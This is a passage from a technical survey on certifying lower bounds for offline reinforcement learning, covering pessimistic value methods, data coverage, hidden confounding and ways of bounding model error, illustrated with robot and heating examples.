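Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, $n$ the number of transitions, and $|\mathcal F|$ and $|\Pi|$ the numbers of candidate functions and policies. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$, is 0 if the class contains the true value function of every policy. In that case, with probability at least $1-\delta$, each true value function passes the test for its own policy, so the minimum can't exceed the true return of any policy in $\Pi$.

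In the robot example with unlimited data on the usual route, this method also gives a lower bound of 5.45. The log doesn't constrain the value of the shortcut, so taking the minimum sets it to 0. If the class excludes values below the known reward of 0.9, the bound rises to 5.53.

With limited data, the threshold can be large. For a million transitions, $\gamma=0.9$, a highest return of 10, a million combinations of function and policy, and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 0.23. This permits a typical violation of about 0.48 per step, which can lower the bound by up to 4.8 even if the data match the policy's occupancy. When rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features and there are few actions, Xie and colleagues' method still needs less data than pessimistic value iteration, by a factor of order $d$.

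The minimisation is hard, and Xie and colleagues describe this version of their algorithm as computationally inefficient. They also give a practical version with slightly weaker guarantees. If the search stops before it finds the minimum, the resulting value may be too high, as with HAMBO's trained adversaries.

### When the class lacks the true value function

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true value function. If it fails, a bound can be wrong no matter how much data there is. Suppose the designer of the robot's function class believes that the shortcut is never worse than the usual route, and includes only functions consistent with that belief. The function that assigns 6 to both actions then fits the log perfectly, and no function in the class that fits as well has a lower value, so the method certifies 6.00. If the shortcut ends in a ditch, the true return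 is 5.53, but the error can't be detected from the log.

Xie and colleagues measure the failure by $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$. For each policy, they take the function in the class that comes closest to satisfying the Bellman equation. Its mean squared violation must be at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ under the occupancy of every policy in $\Pi$. A violation at one step shifts the predicted return by its discounted size, so the start value of this closest function exceeds the true return by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}/(1-\gamma)$. If the threshold is large enough for the function to pass the test,

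$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ b(\pi)-\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the deduction is 1 when $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ is 0.0001 and 10 when it is 0.01. The evaluator needs $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ for both the threshold and this deduction, but can't measure it from the log because it depends on states that other policies would visit. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold requires knowing $\varepsilon_{\mathcal F}$ and leave the problem to future work.

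Realizability, which means that the class contains the target function, is usually enough for supervised learning. Jiang and Xie stress that it is often not enough for reinforcement learning, where researchers use various further assumptions with different guarantees. A common one is Bellman completeness, which requires the backup of any function in the class to also be in the class, at least approximately. Without completeness, the best fit that the evaluator subtracts may be poor. Bad candidates then appear to violate the Bellman equation less than they do and pass the test. This lowers the minimum, so the bound becomes looser but stays valid, whereas a lack of realizability can make it invalid.

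### Conservative Q-learning

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a regulariser to the usual squared error of the regression, and needs neither an uncertainty term nor a search over candidates. The regulariser, weighted by $w$, lowers the values of the actions that the policy would take in the recorded states and, in the main version, raises the values of the recorded actions.

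What lies below the truth depends on the version. If the method only lowers values, and $w$ is large enough, the learned function is at or below $Q^\pi$ for every action in every recorded state. If it also raises the recorded actions, some of them may get values that are too high, but the policy's average value in each recorded state is still a lower bound. The second bound is tighter. In each state, its backup deducts $w$ times

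$$D(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

where $\pi_D$ gives the recorded proportions of the actions. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence, which is 0 if the two policies agree. If the log contains two actions equally often and the new policy takes them 90% and 10% of the time, $D$ is 0.64.

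The deduction has to outweigh the sampling error. According to the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, it does so with probability at least $1-\delta$ if, in every recorded state,

$$w>\frac{C\,R}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{D(s)},$$

where $R$ is the largest absolute reward, $n(s)$ the number of visits, and $C$ a constant that depends on $\delta$ and on how much rewards and transitions vary. Take $C=R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 visits. At $D=0.64$, $w$ has to exceed 0.16. For a policy that takes the two actions 55% and 45% of the time, $D$ is 0.01 and $w$ has to exceed 10. If the policy copies the recorded proportions exactly in some state, no finite weight satisfies the condition. The method then deducts nothing there, although the sampling error remains. A policy close to the old one is usually the easiest to evaluate, but here it needs the largest weight.

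The theorem also assumes a finite table and a log that contains every action in every recorded state. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear functions and to an idealised theory of neural networks, but Xie and colleagues regard extending such tabular arguments to function approximation as only heuristic.

Kumar and colleagues also compared predicted values with actual returns on three tasks. Their method's predictions were too low on all three, while the competing methods, including the minimum over an ensemble of value functions, tended to overestimate. This supports the idea that pessimistic value functions can give lower bounds, but three tasks can't establish a confidence level.

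### COMBO

Conservative Q-learning trains only on recorded states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, extend it with a learned dynamics model. They run the policy in the model, lower the values of the states and actions that it visits there, and raise the values of the recorded ones. For a finite table, each backup deducts

$$w\,\frac{\rho(s,a)-d(s,a)}{d_f(s,a)},$$

where $\rho$ is the policy's occupancy in the model, $d$ is the frequency in the log, and $d_f$ is the frequency in the training data, of which a fraction $f$ is recorded and the rest simulated. The deduction is negative, and so a bonus, where the log has a higher frequency than the policy. Averaged over the policy's visits in the model, it can't be negative.

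For a large enough $w$, the learned value averaged over the starting states is at or below the average true value, $J(\pi)$. This is the bound required for a certificate, but it may not hold for every state. The appendix to *COMBO* (2021) shows that the method overestimates the value of some recorded states, especially those that are common in the log but rare under the policy. A heating controller's bound could therefore be valid on average over all mornings but wrong for frosty ones.

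Yu, Kumar and colleagues designed COMBO to avoid MOPO's error estimator, which they consider unreliable. The estimator is the largest spread that any single network in the ensemble predicts for the next state. On two simulated tasks that required new behaviour, it was a poor guide to the model's real error. COMBO instead uses the comparison of frequencies and a single weight. The frequencies indicate where the policy does something unfamiliar, but not how wrong the model is there, so the weight has to make up for this. According to the proof in the appendix, the weight must outweigh the sampling error and the model's errors in reward and in total variation, accumulated over the run. The validity of the bound therefore still depends on the model error that MOPO had to estimate.

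The robot example shows how much the necessary weight can vary. The table assumes that half of the training data is simulated and that the shortcut really ends in a ditch, while the model predicts a return to the start:

| Share of trips by the shortcut | Plain model | True return | Smallest weight for a valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.03 | 5.53 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 6.30 | 3.32 | 2.84 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

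With a weight of 1, the method gives a valid lower bound for the policy that always takes the shortcut, but its prediction of 5.93 for the policy that takes the shortcut on 1% of trips is too high.

### Why a tuned weight certifies nothing

Nobody sets the weight by these conditions in practice. Kumar and colleagues adjust it automatically during training for continuous control tasks and use fixed constants for video games. Many researchers choose such settings by running the trained policies in the real environment. This identifies weights that produce good policies, but a policy can be good even if its predicted value is too high, because training depends mainly on how the values rank the actions. Too large a weight can keep the policy close to mediocre data, so tuning for return may well favour a weight too small for the lower bound to be valid.

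Yu, Kumar and colleagues choose a weight without runs in the real environment. They try a small set of weights and keep the one with the lowest regulariser, which is the average value of the model-generated actions minus that of the recorded ones. This difference indicates whether unfamiliar actions look too attractive relative to familiar ones. It can't detect that all the values are too high, because adding 5 to every value would leave it unchanged. They acknowledge that no selection rule yet gives one setting that works across datasets.

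On the jumping-cheetah task from MOPO's tests, COMBO's average return was about 5,309, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 741 for conservative Q-learning. As with MOPO, these returns don't show whether the predicted values were valid lower bounds.

### Assumptions compared with pessimistic dynamics

| Approach | Main requirement | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic dynamics | A limit on the error in the predicted next state | The return of every policy |
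| Pessimistic value iteration | A limit on the error of each backup | The policy's value in every state |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism | A function class that contains the true value function, or a known limit on how far it misses | The return of every policy in a given set |
| Conservative Q-learning | A finite table, all actions recorded, a large enough weight | The policy's value in every recorded state |
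| COMBO | A finite table, a weight that outweighs sampling and model error | The average over starting states |

Pessimistic value iteration requires the weaker of the two error limits. A limit on total variation covers the expected value of every function of the next state, but a backup involves only one. For example, the model that always gets the hall light wrong causes no error in a backup whose value function ignores the light. However, a limit derived for one value function doesn't carry over to another. If the electricity tariff changes, the evaluator has to redo the backups and their error limits, while the limits on a dynamics model remain valid.

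Realizability is also harder to check than the accuracy of a dynamics model. An evaluator can compare a predicted temperature with the logged one, but the log contains no correct values to compare a value function with, and the target $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$ depends on the function being tested. A function can therefore satisfy the Bellman equation on every logged transition and still have the wrong value at the start, as the robot's did when it gave both routes a value of 6.

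## What the data must cover

A pessimistic model can give a valid lower bound even for a policy that goes where the log has no data, because the model treats anything it can't predict as the worst possible outcome. Coverage determines whether the bound is high enough to be useful. In the delivery robot example, the halting model gave a certified lower bound of 0.9 on the return of the policy that always takes the untried shortcut, but the true return may be 9.

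### How far a halting model can underestimate

The lower bound from MOReL is one half of a theorem. The other half limits how far the return in the altered model can lie below the true return. With rewards between $-R$ and $R$, Kidambi and colleagues prove that

$$J_{\text{halt}}(\pi)\ \ge\ J(\pi)-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)-\frac{2\gamma R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha-\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big].$$

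The terms for the starting states and for the error at known pairs are the same as in the lower bound. In the last term, $T$ is the hitting time, the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair in the real environment. If that never happens, $T$ is infinite and $\gamma^T$ is 0. The last term is the full range of the return, discounted to the step at which the policy leaves the known region.

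The delay before a policy leaves the known region strongly affects its lower bound. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy always leaves the region after 50 steps. At $\gamma=0.9$, leaving can lower the bound by at most 0.05 out of a maximum return of 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, leaving can lower it by up to 60 out of 100.

For the delivery robot, suppose that the shortcut really leads back to the start, as the plain model predicts:

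| Share of trips by the shortcut | True return | Halting bound | Gap | Largest gap the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 6.03 | 5.53 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 6.30 | 3.32 | 2.98 | 5.26 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 0.90 | 8.10 | 10.00 |

The theorem allows larger gaps than the actual ones mainly because it assumes the robot could have earned the highest possible reward after the shortcut.

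Many other results measure coverage by occupancy. Kidambi and colleagues show that $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is at most $d^\pi(\mathcal U)/(1-\gamma)$, where $d^\pi(\mathcal U)$ is the share of the policy's discounted visits that fall on unknown pairs. This bound can be much too high because it counts every visit to an unknown pair, while the halting model loses the rest of the return only once. If a policy enters an unknown region after 50 steps and stays there, then at $\gamma=0.99$ $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ is about 0.6, but the occupancy bound is about 60.

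An evaluator can't observe the hitting time before deployment, but can estimate it by running the policy in the model until it reaches an unknown pair. This works because the model's error is at most $\alpha$ per step up to that point. If most runs halt early, a low bound may reflect missing data rather than a bad policy.

### Concentrability

The usual measure of coverage compares how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the pair occurs in the data. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define the concentrability coefficient $C^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ as the smallest number for which

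$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\le C^\pi\quad\text{for all } s,a .$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the policy's discounted occupancy, scaled to add up to 1, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the data. The coefficient is 1 if the data match the policy's visits exactly, and higher otherwise. If $C^\pi=10$, each pair is at most ten times rarer in the data than under the policy. The single-policy coefficient $C^*$ is $C^\pi$ for the best policy. An older and much stricter condition uses the maximum of $C^\pi$ over all policies.

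In a problem with one state, two actions and one step, $C^*$ is 1 divided by the best action's share of the data. Suppose action A makes up 90% of the log and action B makes up 10%. $C^*$ is about 1.11 if A is the better action and 10 if B is, so an evaluator who doesn't know which is better can't compute it from the log. The evaluator can still compute the coefficient of a given policy. For example, a policy that takes B 30% of the time has ratios of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for A and 0.3/0.1 = 3 for B, and its coefficient is the larger ratio, 3.

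In this setting, the lower-confidence-bound method subtracts a penalty from each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest result. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)/(2N(a))}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $N(a)$ the number of times the log contains action $a$. With 1,000 records and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is about 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, the chosen action falls short of the best one by at most

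$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^*\log(2|\mathcal A|/\delta)}{N}},$$

provided that the log's size $N$ is at least $8C^*\log(1/\delta)$. This comes to 0.14 if A is the better action and 0.42 if B is. To guarantee 0.14 in the latter case as well, the log would need 9,000 records.

### Lower-confidence-bound value iteration

For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a discounted version of pessimistic value iteration, with a penalty that shrinks as the number of records of a state-action pair grows. They split the data at random into equal shares, one for each sweep and one to choose an initial policy, so that the values from earlier sweeps don't depend on the current sweep's data. If a state's new value is no higher than its old one, the method keeps the old value and action.

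Their analysis separates validity from tightness. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the penalties cover all the estimation errors, and the computed values then never exceed the true values of the current policy. This holds whatever the coverage, and $C^*$ plays no part in the proof. The coefficient matters only for how far the final policy falls short of the best one. With $S$ states and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is at most of order

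$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The required amount of data is therefore proportional to $C^*$. It also grows with the fifth power of the effective horizon, so going from $\gamma=0.9$ to 0.99 multiplies it by 100,000. No method can improve much on the dependence on $S$ and $C^*$ unless $C^*$ is close to 1, but the horizon's exponent could perhaps fall from five to three.

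The constants in the proof are too large for practical certificates. With a million transitions, 100 states, 10 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, the proof splits the data into shares of about 7,200 transitions each. The penalty for a state-action pair exceeds the highest possible return unless a share contains at least about 31,000 records of that pair. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider the splitting unnecessary in practice, but a certificate without it would need a different proof.

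### Evaluating one policy takes less data than learning one

We can evaluate a fixed policy accurately from a log that covers only what that policy does. The true-occupancy form of the simulation lemma weights each model error by how often the policy encounters it. If a heating policy never uses the high setting, the model's errors about that setting don't affect the policy's predicted return.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares the standard assumptions for finite problems. Evaluating a policy requires its state frequencies and action probabilities to have finite ratios to those of the behaviour policy. The paper also assumes that the log can contain every state. For learning the best policy, the weakest assumption is that the log covers every state and action that one optimal policy reaches.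 Accurate estimates for all policies at once require data on every state and action that any policy could reach.

These are conditions for an estimate to be close to the truth in both directions, but a lower bound can be valid without any of them. For the robot that takes the untried shortcut on 1% of trips, $C^\pi$ is infinite because the policy visits a pair missing from the log. The halting bound is still 5.53, and the true return is at most 6.03. Rashidinejad and colleagues mention a suitable relaxation that applies the ratio only to a subset of pairs and accounts separately for visits outside it.

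Steier's survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) advises practitioners to estimate coverage first and to hold back deployment if it is poor. This is sensible for methods whose estimates assume good coverage. Poor coverage already lowers a pessimistic bound, so a policy whose bound still meets the required level doesn't need a separate coverage test. If the bound falls short, a coverage estimate is still useful because it indicates which data to collect.

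Good coverage isn't always enough for a tight bound if the evaluator uses a limited class of value functions. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, reviews a 2022 result that accurate evaluation can require an amount of data that grows with the number of states, even if the data cover all policies and the class contains every policy's true value function. No general method can therefore guarantee tight lower bounds from less data, since a valid bound within $\varepsilon$ of the truth is also an estimate with that accuracy.

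Tkachuk and colleagues show that complete recorded episodes avoid the problem if the value functions are linear in $d$ known features and the behaviour policy is known. Their method uses the connection between successive steps, which separate transitions lack. It needs on the order of $C_0^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $C_0$ is the coefficient for all policies and $H$ is the horizon. This number no longer depends on the number of states, but doubling the horizon multiplies it by 128. If the class is only known to contain the value function of the policy under evaluation, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

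### When the best policy leaves the data

Pessimism can't recover what the log doesn't contain. When Kidambi and colleagues gave MOReL an equally large log from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, the average returns were much lower:

| Task | Log from a random policy | Log from a partly trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| Running cheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
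| Walking robot | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 1,001 | 3,663 |

Their Proposition 4 shows that no other method could avoid such losses in the worst case. The proof uses a chain of states in which only the last state gives a reward. In each state, one of three actions leads forward, but the log contains only the step from the first state to the second, one action that leads back, and what happens at the end of the chain. A policy learned from this log has to guess the right action in nearly every state. For any way of guessing, there is a version of the chain in which the policy takes extremely long to reach the end.

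Suppose $\gamma=0.999$, the chain has 70 states, and 2% of episodes begin at the far end, while the rest begin in the rewarding state. The best policy's return is about 999 out of 1,000. In the worst version of the chain, a policy learned from the log earns almost nothing in the 2% of episodes, so its return is about 980. Only about 0.13% of the best policy's discounted visits fall outside the log, but the learned policy loses 1.9% of the return. In general, if a share $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's visits falls outside the log, the unavoidable loss can be of order

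$$\frac{R\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}} .$$

The formula applies only to small $\varepsilon$. It matches the limit that MOReL achieves with unlimited data, apart from the logarithm and constants.

The halting bound is still valid in this example. It is 980 for the best policy, because 2% of episodes halt soon after the start and earn nothing more. No method could certify a higher return for this policy, because the log is equally consistent with a chain in which the same actions never reach the end.

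### Nothing follows from the data alone

In the chain, the evaluator at least knows which pairs the log contains. When states are continuous, a policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so every prediction depends on an assumption about what happens between the logged points. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that every certificate requires such an assumption.

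They consider a robot with a simulator, a small number of recorded transitions from the real system, and a fixed sequence of actions, for instance one that a learned policy has produced. A certifier must return a tube, which is a set of possible states for each time step, and declare the plan safe if the tube avoids all obstacles. It may also decline. They call the result a trilemma because a deterministic certifier can't have all of the following properties once the plan passes through a region without data:

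- It is sound, so the tube contains the path of every system that fits the data.
- The tube has a finite width.
- It assumes nothing about the simulator's error away from the recorded points.

The proof constructs two systems that both fit the data. It starts with a system that fits and chooses a small region that the plan passes through once and that contains no recorded point. One copy of the system adds a smooth bump of height $a$ to the dynamics inside that region, and the other subtracts it. Both copies agree with every record, so the certifier receives the same input and must give the same answer for both. But after the plan passes through the region, their states differ by $2a$. A sound tube must contain both states, so it must be at least $2a$ wide. Since nothing limits $a$, the tube must be infinitely wide, or the certifier must decline.

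A lower bound on return can be given even where data is missing, because returns, unlike positions, have a known minimum. But in a continuous system, nearly every state-action pair is unknown unless we make an assumption about unrecorded points. Without one, a model that halts at unknown pairs would stop at the first step, and the bound would be almost worthless.

Huang and colleagues solve part of the problem by assuming a Lipschitz bound on the simulator's error, which limits how fast the error can change between nearby states and actions. Suppose a simulator of the house predicted a temperature 0.10 degrees too low in a recorded transition, with a measurement error of at most 0.02. If the simulator's error changes by at most 0.01 for each degree of outdoor temperature, then on a day 5 degrees colder its prediction is between 0.03 and 0.17 degrees too low. A record from a more similar day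 would narrow this range. The method combines the ranges from all the records and carries the remaining uncertainty forward along the plan.

Even with limits on the error and its derivatives, a sound tube can't become arbitrarily narrow, because two smooth systems can still differ in the gaps between records. The plan may also amplify the difference. If differences grow by 5% per step, they are about 2.7 times as large after 20 steps. Adding records inside a gap helps because smooth systems can differ less across a narrower gap. When curvature is the binding limit, halving the gap's width reduces the largest possible difference within it to a quarter.

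More records don't help if they come from regions the plans don't visit. In a simulated test with a car-like vehicle, Huang and colleagues compared their method with one that fits a single error margin to all the data. They increased the number of records from 25 to 400, all collected in the same corridor. For plans outside the corridor, the share of true paths that stayed inside the single-margin tube fell from 42% to under 5%, because the extra records narrowed the tube but contained no data from outside the corridor. Their own method certified none of these plans. Inside the corridor, the share of safe plans it certified rose from 49% to 98%. In another test, with plans from a learned policy, moving the same 400 records to the regions those plans visited raised the share of safe plans certified from 70% to 97%.

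The data can refute a smoothness bound if two records differ by more than it allows, but can't confirm it. Huang and colleagues also tested a bound that was too small by a factor of about 32. All the records were consistent with this bound, but because it was false, the method certified a plan that hit an obstacle. A valid smoothness bound therefore has to come from knowledge of the system. The theorem also covers only deterministic systems and fixed action sequences, whereas a policy that reacts to what it observes may correct some of the deviation.

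### Hidden causes of the recorded actions

Some problems remain even if the log has plenty of data on everything the policy does. Suppose half of all days were dry, operators sent a delivery robot up a steep ramp only on those days, and nobody recorded the weather. The logged ramp trips succeeded 95% of the time, but trips on wet days would have succeeded only 20% of the time. A new policy that takes the ramp every day would therefore succeed on 57.5% of days, but a model learned from the log predicts 95%.

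This is hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both the recorded action and its outcome. It can make the bound invalid. More data only shrink the error margin around the wrong number, and concentrability doesn't reveal the problem, because the log contains many ramp trips. If operators had instead used the ramp only in emergencies, when conditions were bad, the model would underestimate it, and the bound would be valid but loose. It's impossible to tell from the log alone which case applies.

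Hidden confounding can't arise if the recorded actions depended only on recorded variables and chance. An automatic thermostat whose inputs are all in the log meets this condition, but manual overrides by a household member may not. Choosing some actions at random during data collection also removes the problem for the records of those actions.

Otherwise, the evaluator can use sensitivity analysis, which replaces the assumption of no hidden influence with a limit on its strength. In the example, suppose the ramp would have failed at most $\Lambda$ times as often on the days when operators avoided it as on the days when they used it. The failure rate of the new policy is then at most the average of 5% and $5\Lambda\%$. With unlimited data, the certified success rates are:

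| Assumed limit $\Lambda$ | Certified success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 95% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 7 | 80% |
| 16 | 57.5% |
| No limit | 47.5% |

The true value of $\Lambda$ here is 16, so any smaller limit gives an invalid bound. We can't determine this number from the log, but the analysis shows how much the conclusion depends on it. If the required success rate is 80%, the policy passes only if $\Lambda$ is at most 7. People who know the operators and the ramp can judge whether that is plausible.

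A hidden condition can persist over several steps, so a limit on its average effect isn't enough. Suppose a delivery fails only if the robot fails on two ramps in a row. If the weather were independent at each ramp, the delivery would succeed about 82% of the time. But the ramps are wet on the same days, so it succeeds only 68% of the time. A worst-case model must therefore include the dynamics under each hidden condition, not just their average.

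### Changes after the data were collected

An error bound computed from a log applies only to the environment that produced the log. If the owners of a house replace the boiler or remove insulation, a model learned from earlier data may be wrong even at state-action pairs with thousands of records. The halting model still treats these pairs as known, so its lower bound on performance can become invalid, and more data from before the change would not help.

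The evaluator can allow for a limited change in the environment by adding it to the model's error. Suppose the new environment may shift up to 0.001 of the next-state probability at every step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a deduction that is valid in general must be at least 9, out of a maximum return of 100, even if the model describes the old environment perfectly. The evaluator has to get the size of the possible change from outside the log. Differences between several past winters can suggest a plausible figure, but they don't guarantee that the next change will be as small.

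A change in where episodes begin is less serious. If the transition probabilities stay the same, the model is still accurate at known state-action pairs, so the evaluator only has to update the starting distribution or lower the bound to account for the difference.

### Rare events

A bound can be valid even if a rare event is missing from the log. If the event can happen only after an unknown pair, the halting model already gives that pair the lowest possible value. If it can happen after a known pair, a correct error bound allows for it. After 10,000 independent records without a breakdown, a breakdown probability of up to about 0.0003 is compatible with the data at 95% confidence. If a permanent breakdown could occur at any step with this probability, the deduction at $\gamma=0.99$ would be about 2.9 out of 100. With 100,000 records, it would be about 0.3.

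This calculation fails if the records aren't independent. A log of one winter at quarter-hour intervals has about 8,600 transitions, but if a severe frost occurs once in ten years, the log probably has no example of one. Recording every minute would multiply the number of transitions by 15 without adding another winter. An evaluator who treats the transitions as independent would then set the error limit too low, and the bound could be invalid.

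The bound is also invalid if a rare event is worse than the model's worst case. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues set MOReL's halting penalty to the lowest reward in the log minus a tuned amount of at most 200. If the most expensive quarter-hour in a heating log cost 1 euro and a burst pipe costs 5,000 euros, subtracting even 200 is far too little.

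## Obtaining a bound on the model's error

MOReL, MOPO and HAMBO all assume a bound on the model's error. In a finite system, an evaluator can derive that bound by counting observed transitions. In a continuous system, the evaluator also has to assume something about how smooth the dynamics are. For neural networks, most researchers use an uncertainty measure with no guarantee.

### Counting in finite systems

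Suppose a system has $D$ states and $m$ state-action pairs, and the evaluator observes $n$ independent next states for each pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the observed frequencies lie within

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{D\log 2+\log(4m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true probabilities in total variation, for all pairs at once. This $a_n$ is a concentration radius. Total variation is the largest error over all sets of next states, and there are $2^D$ such sets. For one set and one pair, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above $a_n$ to $2e^{-2na_n^2}$. Adding this up over all sets and pairs gives $\delta/2$, and the other half of $\delta$ covers errors in learned rewards.

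With 10 states, 20 state-action pairs, 1,000 samples of each pair and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.085. Over 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the simulation lemma then gives a deduction of about 3.8 from a maximum return of 10. To reduce the deduction to 0.5, the radius has to fall to about 0.011, which requires about 58,000 samples per pair, or nearly 1.2 million in total.

Halving the radius takes four times the data, and no method can improve on this inverse-square rate. Zhu and colleagues show this with a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either 51% or 49% of the time. By their formula, any method needs at least about 1,650 samples to pick the better action 95% of the time in both cases.

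The radius also grows with the number of states. With 10,000 states and two actions in each, 1,000 samples per pair give a radius above 1, which is vacuous. A radius of 0.085 would need about 485,000 samples per pair. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If the evaluator knows that only three particular next states can follow each pair, there are only $2^3$ sets to consider, and 1,000 samples per pair give a radius of about 0.09.

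The radius $a_n$ bounds the error of the observed frequencies, but the evaluator may prefer a different model, such as a neural network. That model's error is at most $a_n$ plus the total variation distance between its predictions and the observed frequencies, even if the evaluator trained the model on the same samples.

Zhu and colleagues assume that the evaluator can request fresh samples of any pair, which usually requires a simulator. In a log, however, the number of records per pair depends on what the behaviour policy did. Zhu and colleagues also give a radius that holds for all sample sizes at once, obtained by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/(n(n+1))$. This radius is also valid for a log if the process is Markov, because the successive next states of a pair are then independent draws. In the example with 10 states, the radius at 1,000 records rises from 0.085 to about 0.12. With an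 error limit of 0.05, MOReL needs about 6,400 records of a pair before it can treat the pair as known.

### Gaussian-process margins

Counting fails in continuous systems because almost no state occurs twice. A Gaussian process instead uses nearby records to predict the outcome at a new input $x$, here a state and an action. It gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with the distance from the data. The user chooses a kernel, a function that sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs are related.

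Each kernel defines a space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and a norm $\|f\|$ that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. If the true function $f$ belongs to this space, its norm is at most $B$ and the records contain no noise, then

$$|f(x)-\mu(x)|\le B\,\sigma(x)\quad\text{for every }x .$$

If the records are noisy, the factor multiplying $\sigma(x)$ is larger and the statement holds with a stated probability. HAMBO's theory uses such margins.

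Suppose $f$ is the change in a house's temperature over the next 15 minutes, and the kernel is scaled so that $\sigma$ is 1 where there are no data. If $B$ is 2 degrees, the margin is 0.1 degrees at a point near the data where $\sigma=0.05$, and 2 degrees far from the data. If the true norm is 10 degrees, the error at the nearby point can be as large as 0.5 degrees, so the margin there may be too small.

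The norm bound can't come from the data alone. Without noise, $\mu$ is the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the records, and the true function satisfies

$$\|f\|^2=\|\mu\|^2+\|f-\mu\|^2 .$$

The data determine $\|\mu\|$, which is a lower bound on the true norm, but they contain no information about $\|f-\mu\|$. A sharp dip between two records, like the bump in Huang and colleagues' proof, can make the true norm arbitrarily large without affecting the fit.

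Engineers can't usually supply the bound either. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) considers it impossible at present to derive one from typical engineering knowledge. The paper studies a method that tries out settings on a real system and uses Gaussian-process margins to avoid unsafe ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that too small a norm bound can easily lead to safety violations. If the bound is far too large, the method can get stuck because no untried setting appears safe. Similarly, a certified lower bound on performance can be invalid if the norm bound is too small and vacuous if it is far too large.

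According to the review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), practitioners often just multiply $\sigma$ by a constant factor. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, but still assumes that the function belongs to the kernel's space. No such estimate can rule out the hidden dip without a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

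Another approach avoids the norm by assuming that $f$ is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) derives computable margins from this assumption. The probability in the guarantee then refers to functions drawn from the prior, but the real house is a single function that may not be typical of them. The kernel's settings, such as the distance over which outcomes remain related, also have to be right. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) widens the margins to cover a range of settings. The data can help narrow that range under the random-draw assumption, but according to the paper there is no apparent similar way to narrow it for a fixed unknown function.

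### Simulation-gap functions

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, measure a model's error directly and then extend the result to unsampled states. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed, random simulator that stands in for the real system. For each coordinate of the next state, they look for a function $\gamma(x,u)$ that is at least as large as the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average outcome, for every state $x$ and input $u$. The procedure has four steps:

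1. Choose sample states so that every state lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them.
2. For every sample state and every possible input, run the simulator for one step many times and average the results.
3. Fit the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a linear one, that exceeds the measured difference at every sampled point by a tolerance $\delta_1$.
4. Add $L\epsilon+\delta_2$ to the fitted function, where $L\epsilon$ covers the states between the samples and $\delta_2$ is a second tolerance for sampling error.

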